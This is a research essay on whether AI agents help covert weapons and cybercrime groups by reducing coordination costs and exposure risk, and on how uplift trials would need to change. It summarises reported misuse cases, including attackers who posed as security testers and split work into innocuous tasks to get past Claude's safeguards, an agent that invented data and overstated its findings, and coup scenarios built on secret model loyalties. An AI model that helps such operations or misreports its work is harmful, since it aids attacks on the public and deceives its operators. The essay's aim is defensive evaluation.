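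The cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The same leader ran the chemical and biological programmes with the same money and need for secrecy, so poor organisation can't fully explain why only the chemical one killed people. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that biological work requires "a hands-on feel". The comparison between the programmes isn't perfect, because different specialists did the technical work, but it suggests that skill mattered independently of management.

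### Why secret groups keep receipts

Secret groups also have a management problem that ordinary firms don't, which Shapiro (2013) describes in *The terrorist's dilemma* as a trade-off between control and secrecy. To control members, leaders need reports, accounts and regular contact, but the police can use all of these to find the group. If leaders give them up, members may waste money, choose the wrong targets or do nothing.

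In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) explain why terrorist leaders so often accept the risk of keeping records. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on luck, so a leader can't tell from one failure whether a member was careless or unfortunate without a record of what that member did before. He also has few people to choose from and can't easily dismiss anyone, so he needs milder punishments, which depend on remembering who did what. And since leaders risk death or capture, a group that writes nothing down may lose what they knew.

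In the late 1990s, one senior al-Qaeda figure rebuked another in writing over the cost of a family trip to Egypt. The second man had received 75,000 rupees, spent 40,000 on reservations and kept the rest. To find out how common such problems were, Shapiro and Siegel examined 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist organisations between the 1880s and the present.

| What the memoir describes | Memoirs, out of 90 |
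|---|---|
| Significant problems because members wanted different things | 57 |
| Three or more levels of authority | 65 |
| Monitoring that left records the authorities could use | 25 |

The last figure may be too low, because terrorists who write memoirs tend to leave out the paperwork. Keeping such records is dangerous. In 1986, French police found a large store of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of damaging raids. The following year, French police captured an ETA leader who was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

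AI agents could ease this trade-off by replacing members, because an agent doesn't pocket travel money or quarrel over targets, so the leader needs fewer records about people. But an agent that coordinates the remaining members could make the trade-off harder, because it needs to know who is doing what and would hold in one place the information that a careful group keeps apart. The developer may be able to monitor the agent's use if it runs on the developer's servers, and the police can seize the group's own computers if it runs on those. Agents are therefore more suitable for a secret group as substitutes for members than as managers of a larger team.

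### How risk grows with numbers

Every additional member might refuse to go on, tell someone or defect to the police. Suppose, as an illustration, that each member has a chance p of exposing the group in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n members does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 percent, the risk grows as follows.

| Members | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure within five years |
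|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 8% | 33% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

In this model, the risk depends only on the total number of person-years, so four people who work for five years run the same risk as 20 people who work for one. An agent could therefore reduce the risk by replacing members or by finishing the project sooner. Cutting a group from 20 to four would lower the risk in the first year from 33 to 8 percent.

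The assumption that the risk is constant and equal across members is crude. Compartments help, because a member who doesn't know the plan can't reveal much of it. For Aum, the relevant number was closer to the dozen people in the inner circle than to the 10,000 members. Shared crimes can also keep people from leaving. Bleek thinks Aum's earlier offences had this effect on the inner circle, and the cult killed a disillusioned member who tried to leave. But one arrest can expose everyone, and recruitment adds a risk that the formula leaves out, because a person who turns down an invitation to join may still go to the police.

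A secret group hiring a specialist has to weigh the risk of exposure as well as the salary. An agent with only moderate expertise could therefore be worth more to the group than to a firm, even if it did not improve coordination among existing members.

### Taking power without many helpers

People's refusal to help can stop a project even when it no longer needs to be secret. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for willing helpers has long limited who can seize a government. Someone who tries to take power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need to persuade them, so a very small group, or even one person, might succeed.

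Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone with access to an AI system's development could give it a secret loyalty before the army or the government adopts it. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

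This argument concerns consent more than coordination cost. An army already passes on orders efficiently, and AI would add a force that doesn't refuse them. The argument also depends on AI that can take over these jobs, including machines that can use force. A would-be dictator whose AI only wrote excellent plans would still need people to carry them out.

Developers could, however, train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which could provide some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide now. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against such help, along with checks for secret loyalties. But thousands of copies of one model may all make the same choice. Someone who removes a model's tendency to refuse changes every copy at once, whereas a plotter has to persuade soldiers a few at a time.

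### What an agent could and couldn't replace

An agent could do some of the work that past weapons programmes did badly. The closest human equivalent is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in a draft of her book, called the "transactional engineer", someone who links the parts of a programme so that they work towards the same goal. Montgomery's example is Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and was, in Montgomery's view, a better manager than scientist. An agent could keep track of results and explain them to other specialists, but it would be less able to build the trust that makes people admit their mistakes.

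Agents could also replace some members, especially those who plan, translate, keep accounts or write software. How much this reduces the risk of exposure depends on how many people do such work. Suppose eight members of a group of 20 work only at a computer, and the other 12 handle materials, run equipment or look after the premises. If agents replace all eight, the chance of exposure in a year falls from 33 to 22 percent. Cutting the group to four would reduce the risk much more, to 8 percent.

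Materials and premises are harder to replace. An agent can help someone look for a supplier, but the supplier may ask questions or report a suspicious order. Someone also has to do the physical work, and in the Active Site trial, many novices with a workable plan still failed at it. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI doesn't overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools require new expertise. This view predates today's agents. In early 2026, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told Transformer he expected agents to run specialised biological tools within a few years and explain the results in plain language. If so, people would need less expertise to use the software, but they would still need practice in a laboratory.

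Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, distinguishes an AI "lab coach", which teaches laboratory skills, from an AI "ops coach", which helps plan and carry out an operation, including avoiding detection. He estimates that if AI became good enough at both, and nobody took further precautions, the annual chance of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic would rise from about 0.15 to 1 percent. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower estimates, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

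In Righetti's estimates, the increase in risk comes from more people being able to do the laboratory work and a larger share of them trying. The share whom the authorities would catch or otherwise stop stays the same. His model therefore gives skill a large role, but it doesn't show whether coordination matters more, because it leaves out larger groups, where coordination costs would be highest. The estimates are also very uncertain. His range for the risk with AI is 0.15 to 13 percent a year.

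The researchers whom Transformer interviewed disagree about why biological attacks have been so rare. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that people understand the operational side less well than the laboratory work that most evaluations test. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University doubts that anyone can tell whether knowledge is the main barrier, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in history. She adds that people with the skills to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, which suggests that willingness is a major constraint. If very few people have both the skill and the motive, AI that supplies skill could be more dangerous than AI that helps existing experts work together.

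Better coordination would probably help most in a state programme that already has money, laboratories and experienced scientists but can't combine their work. The Soviet programme was like this for decades. But to benefit, its leaders would have had to give an agent access to information they had compartmentalised to keep the programme secret.

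## Recorded cases of AI agents standing in for a criminal or state team

Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have published accounts of people who used AI for crime, espionage and weapons work. If the coordination hypothesis is right, AI should have helped these people mainly by coordinating the parts of an operation, rather than by supplying skills or repeating familiar work against many more targets.

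### One operator and at least 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 or more, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

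Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the demands. In a criminal team, different people might do these jobs, and whoever wrote the demand would need to learn what the others had found. Here one agent kept that information from one job to the next, and a file of standing instructions meant the operator didn't have to explain the plan again in each session.

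Claude seems to have reduced the work of coordination here, but it also wrote software for the attacks and gave technical guidance. The operator probably wasn't a beginner, since the instructions set out preferred ways of working. Anthropic's account doesn't show how far the operator would have got with the same technical help but no help connecting the stages.

Two other cases in the same report are clearer examples of AI supplying skill. North Korean workers held technical jobs at foreign companies under false identities, although they appeared unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude. The regime used to train such workers for years, so training was probably the main limit on the scheme. A seller in Britain offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200, but seemed unable to build it without Claude.

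### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company attributes to the Chinese state, that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its findings. In its shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

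Of the recorded cases, this one fits the coordination hypothesis best. The group mostly used tools that anyone can download, and Anthropic writes that the group's custom software "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". The software divided each attack into tasks, gave them to copies of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Claude also kept records that let one operator take over from another or resume after a break. Each task looked legitimate by itself, so a safety check that examined one request at a time could have missed the operation.

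But people had done much of the integration in advance. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls building this software the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". The 80 to 90 percent estimate covers only tactical work, so it excludes that effort.

The agents also created work for their operators. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. CyberScoop counted at least four stages where a person reviewed the output or sent the model back to work.

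### Many victims, but mostly easy ones

In a case from early 2026, AI increased the scale of an attack but added little depth. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, software and records on a server the attacker had left publicly accessible.

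The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and draft reports. This gave the attacker access to the internal networks of several poorly protected organisations, but the attacker failed repeatedly against better-protected targets and moved on. AWS found that the AI gave technically accurate instructions, but that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan.

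Recovering from errors is part of integration, and neither the attacker nor the AI did it well here. The AI supplied some skill, since the attacker had only low-to-medium ability but ended up with a large collection of custom tools. But most of the harm came from repeating simple work very widely, as we would expect from cheap labour.

### Three teams that existed only on paper

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) examines advanced malware that at first looked like the work of a large, well-funded organisation. Documents that the developer accidentally exposed described three development teams and schedules covering more than 30 weeks, but the malware was growing much faster than the schedules implied. Check Point concluded that an AI model had written the plan and that one person had probably directed the whole project. Check Point's later *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February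 2026* (2026) refers to a single developer and three "virtual teams".

The earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025. By 4 December, the software worked and contained more than 88,000 lines of code. When Check Point's researchers gave the same plans to a similar AI coding tool, it began to produce code that resembled the original.

In this case, AI wrote nearly all the code and, as a manager might, divided the project into parts with specifications and tests. This division let the developer check working software at the end of each stage instead of following every line. The developer still handled testing, integration and changes to the specifications, and Check Point considers this developer more capable than most earlier criminals known to have used AI to write malicious software. The case supports the idea that AI can plan a large project, but it doesn't show AI fitting the finished parts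 together without a skilled person.

### Giving agents the jobs of staff

By 2026, several groups were organising agents much like employees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from the previous nine months. In one, a cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons assigned one copy of Claude to write software, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic says the cell used Claude "in place of human software engineers".

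The members already had hardware and relevant expertise. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The agents replaced colleagues, but the members still had to assign the roles and do the physical work.

A Chinese-speaking espionage group went further and had a lead agent divide work among many others. Saved records let the agents continue from one session to the next, and some of the research ran while the operators were away. The group targeted about 50 organisations. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Chinese undergraduates ran part of this work, but Anthropic identified only two of the operators as undergraduates. Neither was a novice, and one had interned at a security company.

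Propaganda operations provide the clearest evidence of AI doing a manager's work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts and job descriptions, score staff members' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. In other operations, the people producing content worked from shared files of instructions and approved sources, so they "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another", according to Anthropic. This cuts coordination costs, and in a secret group it also means fewer people can identify each other.

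Most of this propaganda reached almost nobody. One French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little sign of a real audience. The operations that reached the most people used state media, including radio and television stations. The others were limited by a lack of attention, and reducing the work of writing and management did little to change that.

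### Scientists who already had the skills

The September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could support biological weapons development as well as medicine. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

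These users already had training, and several had institutional support. For one of them, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Another exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that this researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited.

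Drafting a grant application normally takes expert knowledge and sometimes several colleagues, so an hour's work by AI could reduce the need for both expertise and coordination. But none of the five accounts describes an agent managing laboratory work or linking a team of specialists. They are evidence that skilled people find AI useful in this field, but only weak evidence about whether AI could turn an unskilled group into a working programme. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

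### How large a team would the work have needed?

Investigators often describe the gain from AI as the size of the team it replaced. Klein gave the most specific estimate, telling CyberScoop that the espionage campaign would have taken about ten people. He was vaguer about the 2025 extortion case, saying it would have needed "maybe a team of sophisticated actors" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*).

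| Case | People known or suspected | Team the work would have needed | Grounds for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | One | "An entire cybercriminal team" (Anthropic) | Investigators' judgement |
| Espionage, 2025 | Several operators, number not given | About ten people (CyberScoop, quoting Klein) | Investigator's judgement |
| Network devices, 2026 | One, or a small group | A "significantly larger and more skilled team" (AWS) | Number of victims; volume and variety of software |
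| VoidLink, 2025–26 | Probably one | Three teams for about 30 weeks (Check Point Research) | A plan written by AI |
| Political hacking, 2026 | One | A team of operators (Anthropic) | Number of victims and amount of data |
| Biology, 2026 | Individual scientists and their groups | No estimate | None |

In the political hacking case, one French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and built a searchable database of stolen personal information.

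Check Point's figure is the most precise and the easiest to misread. The plan was for 30 weeks and a version worked after one, but that doesn't establish a thirtyfold gain, because nobody measured how long human teams would take to build VoidLink, and the working version may not have included everything in the plan.

An agent can replace people by having their skills or working faster, as well as by reducing coordination, so even an accurate team size wouldn't show whether coordination was the main saving. To measure the coordination saved, investigators would need to know how much time a team of that size spends explaining, waiting and checking, which none of these accounts includes.

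### Does orchestration mark out the most dangerous users?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that orchestration, meaning how people link agents and tools into an operation, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). The 2025 espionage group scored 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. In their view, the group differed from those users in how it combined the techniques.

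That is weaker evidence for the coordination hypothesis than it seems. The score is built to rise with the model's contribution, so someone who hands a whole operation to an agent will tend to score higher. Guru and colleagues also used a standard list of techniques that has no category for orchestration, so they inferred its importance largely from the espionage case instead of measuring it across all the accounts.

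Their figures for ordinary use point more towards help with single steps. About 69 percent of users used AI to help develop tools or other resources before an attack, while only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network after breaking in. However, the share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

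### What criminals could already buy

Comparing a lone criminal with an AI agent to a full team exaggerates the gain if the criminal could have bought the team's work from others. Before AI agents, criminals could buy stolen access from one supplier, rent ransomware from another and pay a third to launder the proceeds. Each supplier needed only one specialty and the buyer did not have to recruit or manage anyone, so purchases had already replaced much of the coordination in cybercrime.

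Uplift should be measured against what a criminal could do with this market but without an agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal could extort one organisation a month alone, four with bought tools and access, and 16 with an agent as well. The agent's uplift is then a factor of four, not 16. Nobody knows what the attackers in any of the recorded cases could have done with bought tools and access but no agent.

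Buying from criminal suppliers is risky because buyers can't take a dishonest one to court. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details to sell to others. An agent that can do a supplier's job spares the criminal this risk and the effort of finding a supplier. That would reduce coordination costs, even though the reduction comes from the agent's skill.

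AI also helps suppliers. The British ransomware seller used Claude to make a product that buyers could use without AI. A study limited to AI users would miss the buyers' gain.

Covert weapons projects can't rely on a market this well developed, so help with coordination might matter more to them than to cybercriminals. But they also need more physical work, which no agent in these cases did. The cybercrime cases could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much agents would help weapons projects.

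### Doubts about company reports, and the replies

The November 2025 report drew the most criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques it described were all "off-the-shelf" and that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check it. Klein replied in CyberScoop that the company had shared these traces privately with technology firms and research labs. Sharing them privately helps defenders but doesn't let independent researchers test Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI did.

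Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones ordinary tools could have done, or how often people had stepped in. Without those details, the figure of 80 to 90 percent shows who did the work but provides little evidence about uplift.

Others doubted Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Anthropic says the group did it by posing as security testers and giving Claude small tasks without the wider context. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises a broader objection,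 that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step attacks without human input. Models have since completed whole simulated attacks by themselves, so that objection no longer holds in general, though it may have been right about this campaign.

Critics also suspected Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attributing the alarm to people who want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. When the September 2026 report appeared, WDBO (2026) noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

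A company can gain from describing its product as powerful, but these reports also include details that make Claude look worse, such as findings it invented and requests its safeguards failed to block. Anthropic also corrected an early claim that the agents had made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands in total, often several per second.

The best reply to the sceptics comes from AWS and Check Point, which studied the attackers' own files and independently found one person, or very few, producing what looked like the work of a team. These companies sell computing and security services, so they also have commercial interests, but neither was making claims about its own model.

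Their evidence has a different weakness, since both cases came to light because the attackers were careless. More careful groups may have left nothing to find, or may run models on their own computers, where no developer can watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would normally have reason to build its own system, and suggested this one may have wanted to be seen. The published cases are also the ones that companies found most notable. Anthropic says its examples are not typical misuse, and no one has counted the people who tried the same thing with an agent and gave up.

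## How uplift assessments would have to change

No uplift trial or recorded case has yet separated AI's help with steps from its help with integration, so evaluators must choose tests without knowing which kind of help matters more. The workplace evidence suggests a mixture, so evaluators should test both single steps and whole projects, and run at least one study that measures the gap between them.

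| If the coordination hypothesis is | Isolated tests would show | People who gain most | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Little change, even as danger grows | Skilled people who lack a team, and teams that work together badly | Spend most of the budget on whole projects, with skilled participants |
| Partly true | Some of the change | Both skilled and unskilled people | Run both kinds of test on the same project |
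| False | Most of the change | People who lack skills | Test every important step, including the physical ones, and combine the scores |

### Two opposite errors

Testing tasks in isolation can miss improvements in integration because the researcher has already chosen, ordered and connected the steps. In the earlier example of steps and links, better links made the project much more likely to succeed without changing the score on any step.

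Isolated tasks can also make AI look more dangerous than it is if they leave out a physical step that blocks the project. Suppose AI raises the share of people who can write a workable plan from 10 to 40 percent, but only one in 50 people with a workable plan can do the laboratory work. The share who finish rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. The uplift ratio is 4 for both the plan and the project, but more than 99 percent of people still fail. That rise could still matter a great deal if many people tried. If nobody can do the laboratory work, better plans don't increase the share who finish. Evaluators should therefore report success rates as well as ratios, and say which steps they left out.

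A high score on questions can also overstate the danger if people can't put the answers together. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a model anyone can download, correctly answered 52 percent of a set of practical virology questions, compared with 21 percent for human experts. But when ten people without scientific training had five hours to plan a difficult virology project with Beam, nine of the plans scored zero.

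### Why evaluators use isolated tasks

A full rehearsal of a weapons project could produce a weapon, or at least a working plan for one, and laws restrict who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. Evaluators therefore use harmless substitutes or leave something out. Reflection AI and its contractor omitted several key items from the marking scheme for the plans so that the scheme wouldn't help an attacker. This was sensible, but it means a plan could score well while missing something essential.

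Testing whole projects is also expensive. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers interviewed people who had run uplift trials, and several described a trade-off between depth and scope. A trial can give participants a clear protocol and study their hands-on skills in depth, or give them a goal with few instructions and study the whole task. In the second kind of trial, participants can often reach the goal in several ways, but a laboratory may be able to afford the equipment for only one. Having participants plan the work on paper avoids this problem, but many interviewees thought it a highly dubious substitute for real work.

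Trials are also much harder to control when a project lasts for months than when participants do separate tasks in an afternoon. One participant can contaminate shared equipment and ruin other people's samples. People in the control group can use AI at home or hear its advice from someone in the other group.

### How many people a trial needs

Isolated tasks also need fewer participants, because people succeed at them more often and each person can provide many scores. Very few people may finish a whole project, and it takes a large trial to detect a change in a rare outcome. To compare two completion rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the approximate number of people needed in each arm is:

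n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here a depends on the significance level, the accepted chance of finding an effect when there is none, and b depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real effect. At the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84. To tell a completion rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, the trial needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each arm. The AI arm of the Active Site trial, the largest public trial in a laboratory, had 77. A trial with 77 people in each arm has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 percent only if the new rate is about 20 percent or higher.

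| Completion rate without and with AI | Significance level | Power | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 80% | About 430 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.5% | 80% | About 730 |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 95% | About 715 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.5% | 95% | About 1,090 |
| 5% and 25% | 5% | 95% | About 76 |
| 30% and 60% | 5% | 80% | About 39 |

Recent guidance differs on which error to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5 percent level but recommend at least 95 percent power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their argument is better for decisions about releasing a model, while the stricter significance level makes more sense for scientific claims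 about how AI helps, such as the coordination hypothesis.

The required trial size also depends on how much uplift would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. If 5 percent of people finish without AI, 77 people in each arm is about enough to detect a gain of that size. The same trial could easily miss a doubling, which might matter just as much if many people were trying.

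A small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence of safety. In Reflection AI's trial, ten other people planned the same project with another downloadable model, Kimi K3, and eight of them also scored zero. The company called the trial small and not statistically significant, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". One non-zero score among ten people is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could compare the two models but not measure uplift from either.

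Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. If the true completion rate is 5 percent both with and without AI, a study would need roughly 325 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the two rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. Four of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list don't give a sample size.

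### A trial on a harmless project

The easiest way to reduce the number of participants needed is to choose a harmless project that more people can finish. Participants could, for example, build a small air-quality monitor that posts its readings online. This takes electronics, programming, calibration and a weatherproof case. The researchers would provide a budget and a deadline but no list of steps, and count the project as finished if the readings stayed close to those of a reference instrument for a week. Halfway through, they could make one part unavailable, so that participants had to revise earlier choices. If 30 percent of people finished without AI, a trial with about 39 people in each arm could detect a doubling of that rate.

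To separate the two kinds of help, the researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups.

| | No AI help with integration | AI help with integration |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI help with steps** | Internet only | AI keeps the plan, tracks versions and reports parts that don't fit, but gives no technical advice |
| **AI help with steps** | AI helps with one step at a time and sees nothing of the rest | AI does both |

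The top-right group, whose AI should help only with integration, is the hardest to set up, because an AI needs some technical knowledge to notice that two parts don't fit. The researchers could check how well they had separated the two kinds of help by testing some participants from each group on single steps, with correct starting materials. If the integration AI also raised these scores, it would have been helping with skills too. The researchers could also use the scores to estimate how many projects people would finish if they only got better at the individual steps.

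Researchers could first run a cheaper pilot in which some participants get an experienced human project manager instead of AI. The manager would be told to plan and pass on information but do none of the technical work. If this hardly raised the completion rate, coordination probably wouldn't be the binding constraint on this project, and an AI that only coordinated would be unlikely to help much either.

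With four groups, half of all participants get each kind of help, so about 80 people in total would be enough to detect a doubling from either kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether one kind of help works better when people also have the other takes about four times the sample, or roughly 320 people here. The researchers should also decide in advance whether they expect the gains to add or multiply. If each kind of help makes completion 1.5 times as likely, the rate could rise from 20 to 30 percent with either and to 45 percent with both. Adding the two separate gains would give 40 percent, so the combined rate is 5 points higher even though neither kind of help made the other more effective.

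Researchers would test teams next, since a person working alone has no hand-offs for AI to remove. They would have to assign whole teams to a condition, because a member with AI would also help teammates without it. Each team would then count as one result, so a trial with 320 teams of four would need 1,280 people. It therefore makes sense to test individuals first and repeat only the most promising comparisons with teams.

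Two more groups would connect this trial to current agents, one using an agent and the other using a chat version of the same model that can't act or keep its own notes. The AI should also attempt the project alone, with a technician who does only what it instructs. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio for this comparison, S = HAI/max(H, AI), which divides the success rate of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. If people alone finish 10 percent of projects, AI alone 30 percent and the two together 36 percent, uplift is 3.6 but S is only 1.2. Most of the gain would then come from what the AI can do by itself, so a user's lack of skill would provide little protection.

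The conditions should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises fixing the model version, recording how much each person uses it, and giving every group the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that training everyone in AI use, including the control group, could keep the training from giving one group an advantage. It also warns that ordinary search engines now include AI, so an "internet only" control group is harder to arrange than it was a few years ago.

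### What different results would mean

| Main source of the gain | AI help with steps only | AI help with integration only | Individuals and teams | Agent compared with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower coordination costs | Few extra finished projects | Many extra, with unchanged step scores | Teams gain more, if hand-offs between people are the main cost | Agent well ahead on projects but not on steps |
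| Better steps | Many extra, about as many as the step scores predict | Few extra | Individuals with AI catch up with teams of specialists | Agent ahead on projects only if it is also ahead on steps |
| Cheap, fast labour | Many extra under a tight deadline, few when time is ample | Few extra | Individuals catch up if the deadline is tight | Agent ahead mainly under a tight deadline |
| None: another constraint | Few extra | Few extra | Most people and teams stop at the same point | Little difference |

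Real gains would probably have mixed causes. An agent might finish many more projects than the chat version partly because it keeps better notes and partly because it runs its own tests and so does each step better. The single-step scores would show how much of the gain came from doing the steps better, and time records would help explain the rest.

The result would apply directly only to projects like the one tested. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing harmless and dangerous tasks by the same set of features and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Coordination is only one of the 18 features in their example, so two tasks could score as similar overall but differ greatly in coordination. Evaluators interested in the hypothesis should therefore report that feature separately. A harmless biology project would resemble a biological threat more closely than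 an air-quality monitor would, but it would cost more and take longer.

Reports of these trials would also need more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of models, but offers only preliminary advice on human trials. It recommends that evaluators explain how they chose and designed the task. For the results to be useful for the coordination hypothesis, evaluators should also report who chose and ordered the steps, whether a mistake in one step could spoil the next, and what happened when participants got stuck. They should show scores for the steps and for the whole task side by side. Under Reflection AI's marking scheme, for example, a plan could earn most of the marks without working as a whole, because 80 percent of the score came from 14 separate items and only 20 percent from how far the plan worked in sequence.

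### Who the thresholds are about

A trial must also recruit the right people, and companies' safety policies largely determine who those are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one about people with basic training and one about a well-funded team. OpenAI's definitions for its "High" level, reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, focus on novices in biology and chemistry but mention no particular kind of user in cybersecurity.

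| Threshold | Skill | People and money | What the help is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Individuals or groups | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, recent PhDs from top programmes, but no world-leading specialist | A team with, for example, millions of dollars | The best AI models of 2023 |
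| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Not stated | Not stated | Existing limits on the scale of attacks |

Google organises its policy around levels of capability that could lead to severe harm. Vaccaro and colleagues quote Google's promise to track help with "high impact cyber attacks", a phrase that describes the attack rather than the attacker. Google also considers who might steal a model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

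If one skilled person with agents can do a team's work, Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions for biology leave a gap. A biologist with a doctorate, an ordinary salary and no colleagues is neither a novice nor a well-resourced team. A model might help such a person a great deal with planning, scheduling and unfamiliar specialties but be of little use to someone with only basic training. Trials with novices would then find little uplift. Reflection AI's participants were even less like this biologist, since none had a scientific education and they were less qualified than the novices in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

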